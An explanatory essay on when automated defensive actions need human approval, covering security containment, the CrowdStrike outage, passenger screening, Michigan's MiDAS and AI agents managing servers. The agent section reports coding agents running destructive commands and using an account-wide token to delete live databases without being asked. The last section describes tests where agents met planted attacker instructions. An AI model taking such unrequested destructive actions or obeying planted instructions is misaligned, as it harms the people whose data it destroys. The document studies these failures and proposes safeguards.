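The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities, where software already acts without human approval. When a company's security software detects signs that an intruder controls a computer, it can cut that computer off from the network within seconds. A mistake usually means an employee loses about an hour of work, so the case for acting first and reviewing later is much stronger than it is for weapons. The case is weaker when software acts on other people's computers, or on millions of computers at once.

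### Containment and how to undo it

Security teams call these measures containment because they confine an intruder. Ending a session logs out everyone using an account, including an intruder who has hijacked it. Blocking traffic stops connections to or from a suspicious address. Isolating a computer cuts all its connections except, in most products, the one the security team uses to manage it. Resetting credentials makes a stolen password useless, and wiping a disk erases whatever the intruder installed on it.

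The table lists these measures from the easiest to undo to the hardest, with rough times for a single computer or account.

| Measure | How to undo it | Time | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The user logs in again | A minute | Unsaved work |
| Block traffic | Delete the blocking rule | Minutes | Messages and orders that did not arrive |
| Isolate a computer | Reconnect it | Minutes | Work that depended on it |
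| Reset credentials | Give the user a new password | Minutes to hours | Work by programs that had stored the old password |
| Wipe a disk | Restore a backup | Hours to days | Files without a backup, and traces of the intruder |

Correction starts only when somebody notices the mistake. The owner of an isolated laptop will complain almost at once, but a blocked connection to a rarely used supplier may go unnoticed for weeks.

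Wiping a disk is the hardest step to undo and also the least urgent, since isolating the computer first leaves time to decide.

### Why review can usually wait

Intruders can move quickly once inside a network. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) raises an alarm when one computer makes more than 25 log-ins within ten seconds, a threshold chosen to catch the rapid password attempts in a record of simulated attacks. At that rate, an intruder could make another 750 attempts during a five-minute wait for approval.

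Suppose software proposes to isolate 100 office laptops, of which 91 are compromised. Each of the nine wrong isolations stops an employee from working for an hour, until a later review lifts it. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each case before isolation and caught half of the errors would save 4.5 hours of work. But the review would also give each of the 91 intruders ten more minutes. If one in ten used the time to break into another computer, and each of those computers took eight hours to clean, the delay would cause about 73 hours of extra work. The checkpoint would be worthwhile only if the delay caused an average of less than three minutes of extra work per intruder.

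The answer can change for important servers. If wrongly isolating a hospital's records server did as much harm as 100 lost hours, the same reviewer would prevent 450 hours' worth of harm in 100 such cases. The checkpoint would be worthwhile unless intruders on those servers also did much more damage during the delay. An organisation can list in advance the computers that software may not isolate without approval.

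Security teams also receive too many alerts for people to review each one before the system acts. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say a typical team receives 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false. Even with 10,000 alerts, spending one minute on each would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Faster attacks in 2026

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review can now ensure that defenders lose. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of security researchers, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. Because these figures measure how soon attacks begin, not how fast an intruder spreads afterwards, they are better evidence for installing updates quickly than for isolating computers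 without approval.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Fixing known weaknesses beforehand would therefore prevent many attacks without anyone having to choose between speed and human review.

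Waiting may also do less harm than the laptop example suggests. An expert interviewed in *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (2025) points out that most cyberattacks are temporary and reversible. Theft of private data is an important exception.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September blog post in which Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He wrote that attack software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while defensive software often does not. Defenders also act on the live systems they want to protect, where a faulty patch can cut off remote staff and a firewall rule can break part of the business.

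That rule seems too strict for isolating a laptop. In its own framework, the NCSC judges automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and isolating one ordinary laptop does well on most of these criteria. Computer Weekly reports that the agency is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield, whose AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". The agency expects attackers to launch fully autonomous attacks soon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. For now, Chismon's warning still applies, because he considers such defence not ready to be relied on and its safety an unsolved research problem.

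### The Sentinel-RL design

Sentinel-RL, which Vallabhaneni and colleagues developed at Indiana University, is an attempt to let software, under strict limits, contain intruders. It does not leave the decision to a language model, because a large network has more log-in records than such a model can process at once, and the model may guess at what is missing.

A separate program, trained with rewards for correct verdicts, investigates each alert. It receives a numerical summary of the log-ins around the suspicious computer and chooses what to check next, such as the firewall or the directory of user accounts. It cannot give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. One language model then writes an explanation for the human analyst, and another checks whether the evidence supports the proposed action.

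The system may take only reversible actions without approval, such as quarantining a mailbox or ending a session. For every action, it must write a script that an analyst can run with one click to undo it. Before acting, it tests the action in a simulated copy of the network, which could reveal, for example, that the action would cut off the only server that lets people log in. Permanent changes, such as wiping data, need a person's approval.

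The system also needs human approval to disconnect a computer, an action that Vallabhaneni and colleagues class as irreversible. This precaution is sensible for a hospital server, but for an ordinary laptop it delays one of the most useful emergency measures. The paper is also inconsistent about which actions need approval. Elsewhere it requires human approval for any change to the infrastructure, which would rule out any automatic containment.

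### What the Sentinel-RL tests measured

The tests used records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days of activity on 17,684 computers and include simulated attacks. On eight days excluded from the training data, 91% of the events the system flagged were attacks, and it caught 87% of all attacks. In separate timing runs, the system took a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first warning sign to a recommendation on the analyst's screen, and 3.8 of those seconds were spent writing the explanation.

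The paper's abstract describes the 6.3 seconds as a full cycle including human approval, but the timing breakdown has no approval step. The paper also reports no tests of containment, the reversal scripts or the simulated network. It gives good evidence that the system can find intruders in these records, but no evidence yet that its safeguards work.

The share of correct flags would also fall, from 91% to about half, on a network where attacks were ten times rarer and the detector otherwise performed the same. More of the automatic actions would then be mistakes, so the untested reversal scripts would matter more.

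Another detector, LMDetect, caught 99% of the attacks in its developers' tests on the same dataset, and 86% of its flags were correct. At those rates, for every 100 attacks, it would catch 12 more than Sentinel-RL and raise about seven or eight more false alarms. That is probably the better balance if a false alarm only triggers a measure that somebody lifts within minutes, but it is worse if each one takes down an important server.

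### MonsterMind and striking back

Containment affects the defender's own network. In August 2014, *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an agency programme that would go further. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the programme, called MonsterMind, would look for patterns of internet traffic that indicated a foreign attack and could counterattack without human involvement. Snowden said it was still in development.

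This is one person's account. SecurityWeek reports that *Wired* also reviewed some of the leaked documents, but the NSA declined to comment on specifics. It is not publicly known whether the agency finished or used such a system.

Snowden's objection applies to any system of this kind. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so the apparent source may be innocent. He said somebody in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and "then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

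Blocking the hospital's traffic by mistake would be much less harmful. The hospital would lose access to the American network for a while, but its own computers would keep working, and the defender could remove the block. After a counterattack, the defender could not repair the damaged computers, because it does not control them, or undo any response by the Russian government.

Speed is also a weaker reason to automate retaliation than to automate blocking. Once software has blocked the attack, a person can spend hours investigating its source with little added harm. Counterattacks may be more urgent when blocking fails, such as when a flood of traffic is too large for the defender to filter. Even then, the trail could be false, and an attacker who knew about the automatic response could use it to make the United States attack a third country.

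### The CrowdStrike outage

An automatic defence can also do great damage without mistaking anyone for an intruder. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers new rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. The computers crashed, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number affected at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, banks and other critical services.

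CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the company's software. One part was designed for 21 inputs, but the other supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so the software did not need to read it. One of the new rules required the twenty-first value, and the computer crashed when the software tried to read memory past the end of the list.

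CrowdStrike's automated check had approved the faulty rule because the check was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. A human checkpoint might not have helped, because four earlier sets of rules of the same type had worked normally, giving a reviewer little reason to suspect this one.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this spared computers that came online later. The withdrawal did not repair computers that had already crashed. The security software loads early when a computer starts so it can catch malicious programs that also start early. Many of the crashed computers therefore crashed again before they could receive a correction over the network.

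The repair was simple. Somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete one file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. But many administrators had to go to the machines in person, according to TechSpot. If a company had 10,000 affected computers and each took 15 minutes, 50 technicians would have needed 50 hours. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of CrowdStrike installations on Windows were online again.

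An undo step can fail because it depends on the thing that broke. CrowdStrike's update was easy to reverse in principle, since deleting one file removed it, but the company's usual way of changing files needed a working computer. How much of the harm can be undone also depends on how many mistakes happen at once. A technician can reconnect one laptop in minutes, but thousands of simultaneous failures may disrupt a hospital or an airline for days.

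The reversal scripts in Sentinel-RL could fail in a similar way. If the system cut off the server that checks passwords, the analyst might be unable to log in and run the script. The simulated network should catch the obvious cases, but it can miss a connection that nobody has recorded. A security team can test for this by practising the reversal while the usual management system is unavailable, and can keep a separate way to log in. It can also limit how many computers software may isolate in an hour without approval, so that a repeated error does not create more repairs than staff can handle.

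### Staged releases and remote repair

CrowdStrike now releases new detection rules in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, and waits after each stage to check for problems. If it finds one, it can withdraw the rules before they reach everyone. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. Before the outage, they could stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but not on the detection rules.

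A first stage of 1% would have exposed about 85,000 of the 8.5 million computers, and the crashes would have been obvious almost at once. Staged release works even when no reviewer understands the fault, because the fault shows up in the first group of computers. But later groups wait longer for protection, which is dangerous if attackers are already exploiting a new flaw. A short pause is enough to reveal a crash, but subtler problems, such as a gradual rise in false alarms, take longer to appear.

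Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It has also begun letting them run their products outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

For computers that still fail to start, Microsoft made a feature called quick machine recovery generally available in July 2025 (Sandhu, 2025, *Resilience in action for Windows devices*). It starts a separate recovery system, connects to the internet and looks for a repair, so it does not depend on the part of Windows that failed. But Microsoft must first publish a fix, and the feature cannot return a computer to its earlier state (Miller, 2025, *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*). The feature is also off by default on the Pro and Enterprise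 editions of Windows 11, so an administrator has to enable it before the next outage.

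## Automated suspicion of individuals

When software wrongly marks a person as a suspect, the harm can last much longer than when it isolates the wrong laptop. Police may be waiting for that person at the airport, or the state may take money from their wages. European countries screen air passengers by computer, and the law requires a person to review every match. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of benefit fraud, often before anyone had reviewed the case. Although MiDAS did not look for security threats, it is a useful comparison because officials later counted its errors.

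### Ten suspects among a million travellers

Passenger screening faces the same base-rate problem as the hypothetical weapon detector in the first section. If ten of a million travellers are real suspects, a test that correctly classifies 99% of suspects and 99% of everyone else flags about ten suspects and about 10,000 other people, so a flagged traveller has about a one in a thousand chance of being a suspect.

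Human review can improve those odds if reviewers have further evidence. If reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear one of the suspects, about 100 innocent people and nine suspects remain, so roughly one in twelve is a real suspect.

If the delay does no harm, this review is worthwhile unless missing one suspect does more lasting harm than 9,900 needless stops, as it might if the suspect is planning a bombing. But officers who had to question all 10,000 people would have little time for each and might let the bomber go anyway.

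### How Europe screens air passengers

When somebody books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, contact details, payment method and luggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each country the flight leaves or enters. The directive covers flights between the EU and other countries, and governments can extend it to flights within the EU. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's review of the directive (2020).

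The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply risk criteria, which describe travel patterns that investigators associate with crime, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would normally take, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

A match then has to pass two human checkpoints. A member of the unit reviews it and either discards it or sends it to the police or another authority. That authority decides what to do, but may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger on automated processing alone. Since the records arrive at least a day before the flight, a review that takes minutes causes little harmful delay.

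### The 2022 judgment

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. Belgium's Constitutional Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the EU directive behind the law violated fundamental rights. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

They noted that individual review had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches. They did not think this made the screening unsuitable, because it had also identified some passengers who presented a risk. But they held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. Ben Green has objected that human oversight can legitimise flawed systems, and here the promise of review helped to save a system whose matches were usually wrong.

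The court tried to make the human review meaningful. Countries must provide enough staff and set clear, objective criteria for reviewers, who must document their work. If reviewers find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. When a reviewer's conclusion differs from the computer's result, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

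The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reached this conclusion partly because people might not be able to tell why such a program had flagged someone. A reviewer would then have little to check, and a passenger would struggle to challenge the result in court. It is less clear whether a unit could use a model that learned its criteria from data but no longer changes. People could approve such a model before using it, but it might be just as hard to understand.

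Police can also ask a unit to search its stored records after a flight. The court required a judge or an independent authority to approve these requests first. In justified emergencies, the search can go ahead before the review, which must then follow within a short time.

Countries have been slow to amend their laws. Almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was still urging them in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) to do so as soon as possible.

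### What the reviewers discard

According to the Commission's figures for 2019, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11%. That is 5,900 flags per million passengers, of which reviewers discarded 4,800, or about 81%. The court's "at least five out of six" (83%) fits the 2018 figure of 84% but is slightly too high for 2019.

These reviewers do not approve every flag, but the figures do not show what share of wrong matches they catch, because they omit how many of the remaining 1,100 people were also wrong matches. A reviewer who discarded four flags in five at random would produce almost the same percentage.

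The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to parliament, gives more recent German figures, including some outcomes. Germany processed records for 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. The software produced 242,427 cases from databases and only 4,615 from risk patterns. Staff reviewed them all and passed on 100,406, or about 41%.

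Officers then found the right passenger and acted on a wanted-person notice 12,819 times. They made 1,556 arrests, about one for every 114,000 passengers. The other cases that staff passed on were not necessarily mistakes, because many concerned wanted objects, for which the government has no outcome figures, and some passengers never board the flights they book.

The German unit has 100 posts. If half of its staff reviewed matches for 220 days a year, each would handle about 22 a day and could spend around 20 minutes on each, far longer than the 20 seconds reportedly spent reviewing a target in Gaza.

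Critics see the error rate as a reason to end the screening. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the five-in-six figure should itself be ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable. But a search for rare suspects can be useful despite many false positives if reviewers quickly clear innocent people before anyone stops them.

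The EDPB made a stronger criticism in a letter about the Commission's review, pointing out that the Commission had used a small number of case studies to justify processing data on a mass scale. In one case, passenger data showed that three children were travelling alone, and the authorities discovered that the man waiting for them was a convicted sex offender. Preventing such serious harm matters, but a few successes cannot show how often the system works, or how many of these people the police would have found by other means.

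### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's science and public policy programme, STPP (2024). The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Accusations led to fines that could reach tens of thousands of dollars, as FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state seized people's wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

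Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state review of some of the cases found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a separate figure from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure could overstate the error rate for all cases, but the 92% it implies is close to the review's 93%.

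The agency itself says computer errors led to about 40,000 false accusations, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). A 93% error rate across all 53,633 findings would mean almost 50,000 false ones. The totals may differ because the review covered only some cases, or because some people had more than one.

One cause was a fault in importing data into the $47 million system. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS often issued accusations without all the information it needed. A reviewer who noticed the gap could have asked the claimant or employer for the missing facts, though one who had only the same incomplete file might have approved the accusation.

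The European software and MiDAS produced mostly wrong flags, but people discovered the errors at different stages.

| | European passenger screening | MiDAS, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that proved wrong | At least 81–84% in 2018 and 2019 | 93% of the computer-decided cases that the state reviewed |
| Who finds the error | A reviewer, before anyone stops the passenger | The claimant on appeal, or a later state review |
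| If nobody reviews the case | The match should go no further | The accusation stands and the state can collect |

With an error rate this high, even a largely reversible penalty needs human review before it is imposed. Suppose later review could undo 90% of the harm from a false accusation, and a reviewer beforehand would catch half the errors. Given the loss, delay and veto figures in the earlier table, a checkpoint would prevent a loss of about 4.7 and cause a loss of about 1. The delay would probably do little harm in practice, because most of these accusations concerned money the agency had already paid.

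### What repayment did not undo

Claimants sued the agency in 2015. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced that payments would follow in the first quarter of that year, nearly nine years after the case began. Some people had received refunds earlier, when the agency reopened old cases.

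The settlement reached only a small share of the people MiDAS had falsely accused. The Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to those whose first financial loss came on or after 9 March 2015. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims, about 8% of the 40,000 people the agency estimated were falsely accused.

For those who did claim, the state would refund more than 100% of what the agency had falsely said they owed, according to the University of Michigan programme. But Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, acknowledged in a statement from the State of Michigan (2023) that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced". A tax refund that arrives years late cannot pay the rent that was due at the time. Some of the accused had gone bankrupt in the meantime, and others had lost working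 days to hearings. Refunds therefore repaired less of the harm the longer the agency kept the money.

### Volume, consistency and appeals

Authorities have good reason to use software. At one minute per passenger, reading Germany's 2025 bookings would have taken about 1,700 full-time staff. The software reduced 176.9 million passengers to about 247,000 cases, which a much smaller staff could review. This supports using software to choose which records people review, but not to impose penalties. MiDAS flagged about 54,000 cases in almost two years, far fewer than the German unit reviewed in one year.

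Another advantage is that a written rule treats identical bookings the same way, while an officer choosing whom to question may be influenced by skin colour or a bad mood. Supervisors can also inspect the rule for discrimination. But an automated system repeats its errors, and a single data fault can produce thousands of false accusations before anyone sees the pattern.

The right to appeal, which authorities can also point to, was weak in practice in Michigan. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found that the unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that those who did appeal faced a backlog of cases waiting for a judge, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

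An appeal protects people much better if the state cannot collect the money it claims until a judge has heard the case, because the appeal then works as a checkpoint for anyone who files one. People also need to know what they are appealing against. The CJEU held that passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, though authorities may keep the criteria themselves secret at first. If a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

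In autumn 2015, the Michigan agency said its employees would start double-checking the system's findings. This added the missing human review, but only after the state had accused tens of thousands of people.

### Visas and immigration enforcement

The United States has used automated searches to decide which foreigners may stay. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. No error rate for these searches appears to be public. The task is harder than matching a name, because the software has to distinguish support for an armed group from sympathy for Palestinian civilians.

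That spring, thousands of students lost their immigration records through a simpler process. A Homeland Security official told a federal court that staff had checked about 1.3 million foreign students against an FBI crime database and found about 6,400 matches, or roughly 0.5%, close to the share of passengers that European software flagged in 2019. But evidence in the case showed that one official received a spreadsheet of 734 names and within a day ordered staff to terminate all of their records. One student was on the list because of a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped.

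After a wave of lawsuits, the government began restoring the records in late April. The database search was ordinary and required no AI. A person gave the order, but the official approved hundreds of cases together, which left little chance to notice that a charge had been dropped. Waiting would usually have done little harm, because the students were enrolled at known universities and officials could have examined the most serious cases first.

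Immigration officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government records. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had described a match as "definitive" and said an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing that the person was American. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, but if his account is accurate, the practice reverses the European rule that human review takes precedence over the computer. In an inventory published in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed the app as high-impact and already in use, although ICE had not finished assessing its effects.

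### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which usually means comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The same article requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems.

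If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong matches, two catch 75%. If the same resemblance misleads both, or the second trusts the first, the rate may stay near 50%. In Linda Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, adding a second person made no difference. An agency should therefore have reviewers work separately and hide each one's answer from the other until both have decided.

However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for a second verification in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm. The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency's face-matching system may need no second reviewer unless another law requires one.

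The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the obligations for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists biometrics and migration among the affected fields. The duty to review passenger-record matches comes from the separate 2016 directive and already applies.

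The Act's restrictions on live facial recognition by police in public places have also applied since February 2025. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In urgent cases they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the results, although this does not undo any stops or searches they have already made.

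## Software agents: undoing and stopping

Like the operator of a threat-detection system, the operator of an AI agent that manages a company's servers has to choose between approving its actions beforehand and correcting them afterwards. Approving every step uses up much of the time the agent saves. Correcting mistakes later works only if what the agent changed can still be restored.

### A deleted course platform

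On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. By about eleven o'clock the agent had deleted a different site, the course platform of DataTalks.Club, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

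The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases and keeps a record of them in a "state file". Against the agent's advice, Grigorev had put both sites under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing servers and began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed, cancelled the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

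Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and overwrote the current one. The agent then wrote that it would remove the remaining duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner and simpler. But the old file listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, servers and network, and the automatic backups disappeared too.

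Fortune (2026) described a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev could also have vetoed the destroy command, and he let it run because it seemed logical. He needed a list of what the command would delete, and he now reviews that list himself before running anything.

AWS staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Most of the details come from him, but they reflect badly on him, which makes them more credible. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night an automatic job restores a copy of the database and checks that it works.

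### Two routes to the same deletion

Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, which ran in the programming tool Cursor, was working in a test copy of the system when it encountered a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took about nine seconds. The volume held the live database, including three months of reservations, and Crane described 30 hours of disruption.

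Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Railway, the hosting company, explained the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface (API), where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too.

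Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It then restored the data from its disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive's contact with Crane. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the same API command deletes data immediately and permanently. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, but was told that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

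Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on which command caused it and on what the provider is able and willing to do. Customers cannot rely on copies they do not know about. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a less fortunate case, in which a finished season could not air.

Delaying a deletion can protect data better than requiring approval for it. In the earlier example of an irreversible action, the expected loss was 10 without a checkpoint and 6.36 with one. If a 48-hour delay makes 95% of the harm recoverable, the expected loss falls to 0.5 without approval. The delay is the better safeguard unless keeping the data for two more days causes a loss of more than about 5.9. That might happen if the owner urgently needs to remove leaked medical records. The delay protects data only if somebody notices it is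 missing within 48 hours.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed this approach for agents in 2024, in *GoEX*. They argued that people find it hard to judge code before it runs and much easier to judge its result. An agent could therefore act before a person checks its work, provided that the person can undo the action or the system limits the damage it can do.

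An undo function works for actions such as editing a calendar. Nobody can unsend an email, but an operator can confine the damage by letting the agent email only colleagues. In the checkpoint model, an undo function raises the recoverable share, *r*, and confinement reduces the possible loss, *L*. PocketOS had neither protection, because the API deleted data immediately and the token gave access to the whole account.

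To use this approach safely, an operator must know beforehand which actions can be undone. A command's name doesn't reliably indicate this, as Railway's two versions of "delete" show.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, propose five classes for describing whether a mistake is recoverable.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
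|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back exactly what was there | Saving a change in Git, which keeps earlier versions of code | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
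| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending a document to outsiders | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Creating a table belongs in R2 because deleting it again can leave a small internal table behind. Most users would accept that difference, but it is not an exact restoration. For an exact restoration, three conditions must hold:

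- **A complete record.** A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole earlier state.
- **The power to restore it.** The person or agent responsible can already put that state back without anyone else's help.
- **No outside observers.** Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Grigorev's deletion did not meet the power-to-restore condition, because AWS had a copy that only its staff could restore. The PocketOS deletion did not meet the condition either, so with hindsight both belong in R3.

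Disclosure breaks the condition about outside observers, because deleting a leaked file does not retrieve the copies. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Operators who record a reason may lower the class of any action except a disclosure.

The boundary between reversible and irreversible actions is less clear when a notification is only a side effect. Changing a shared calendar entry may send an email to fifty guests, yet the scheme would classify the change by whether someone can restore the entry. Restoring it might not help a guest who has already cancelled a flight because of the email.

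The classes become a safeguard when software applies them before each action. Waghmare and Sufi's program looks up the tool the agent has requested and examines the details of the request, since the same database tool may read one record or delete them all. It treats anything it does not recognise as R4. By default it refers R2, R3 and R4 actions to a person and leaves the rest to the operator's existing settings. If an operator has moved an action to R1 because a backup makes it restorable, the program, which does not make backups itself, requires confirmation that the backup exists before the action goes ahead.

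### How well the labels held up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 in R0 and 115, about 21%, in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that an exact undo is uncommon.

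Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 labels and rated 148 of them. Only 75, about half, matched the draft. This was not an independent test, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI missed that a search tool could also write a file.

Most of the disagreement was over tools in the middle of the scale. Ratings matched for 85% of the R0 and R4 tools but only 21% of the others. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi agreed with one label and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers the overall match rate. Weighting the classes by their size raises it to about 74%. But an agent may use R1 tools to change things without asking, so it could do real damage if a tool is wrongly labelled R1.

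### What the guard would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi tested the scheme on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 runs, the agent encountered instructions planted by a simulated attacker. The other 1,209 were harmless tasks, such as helping an airline's customers. The table shows how often three rules would have paused the agent to ask for approval.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
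|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

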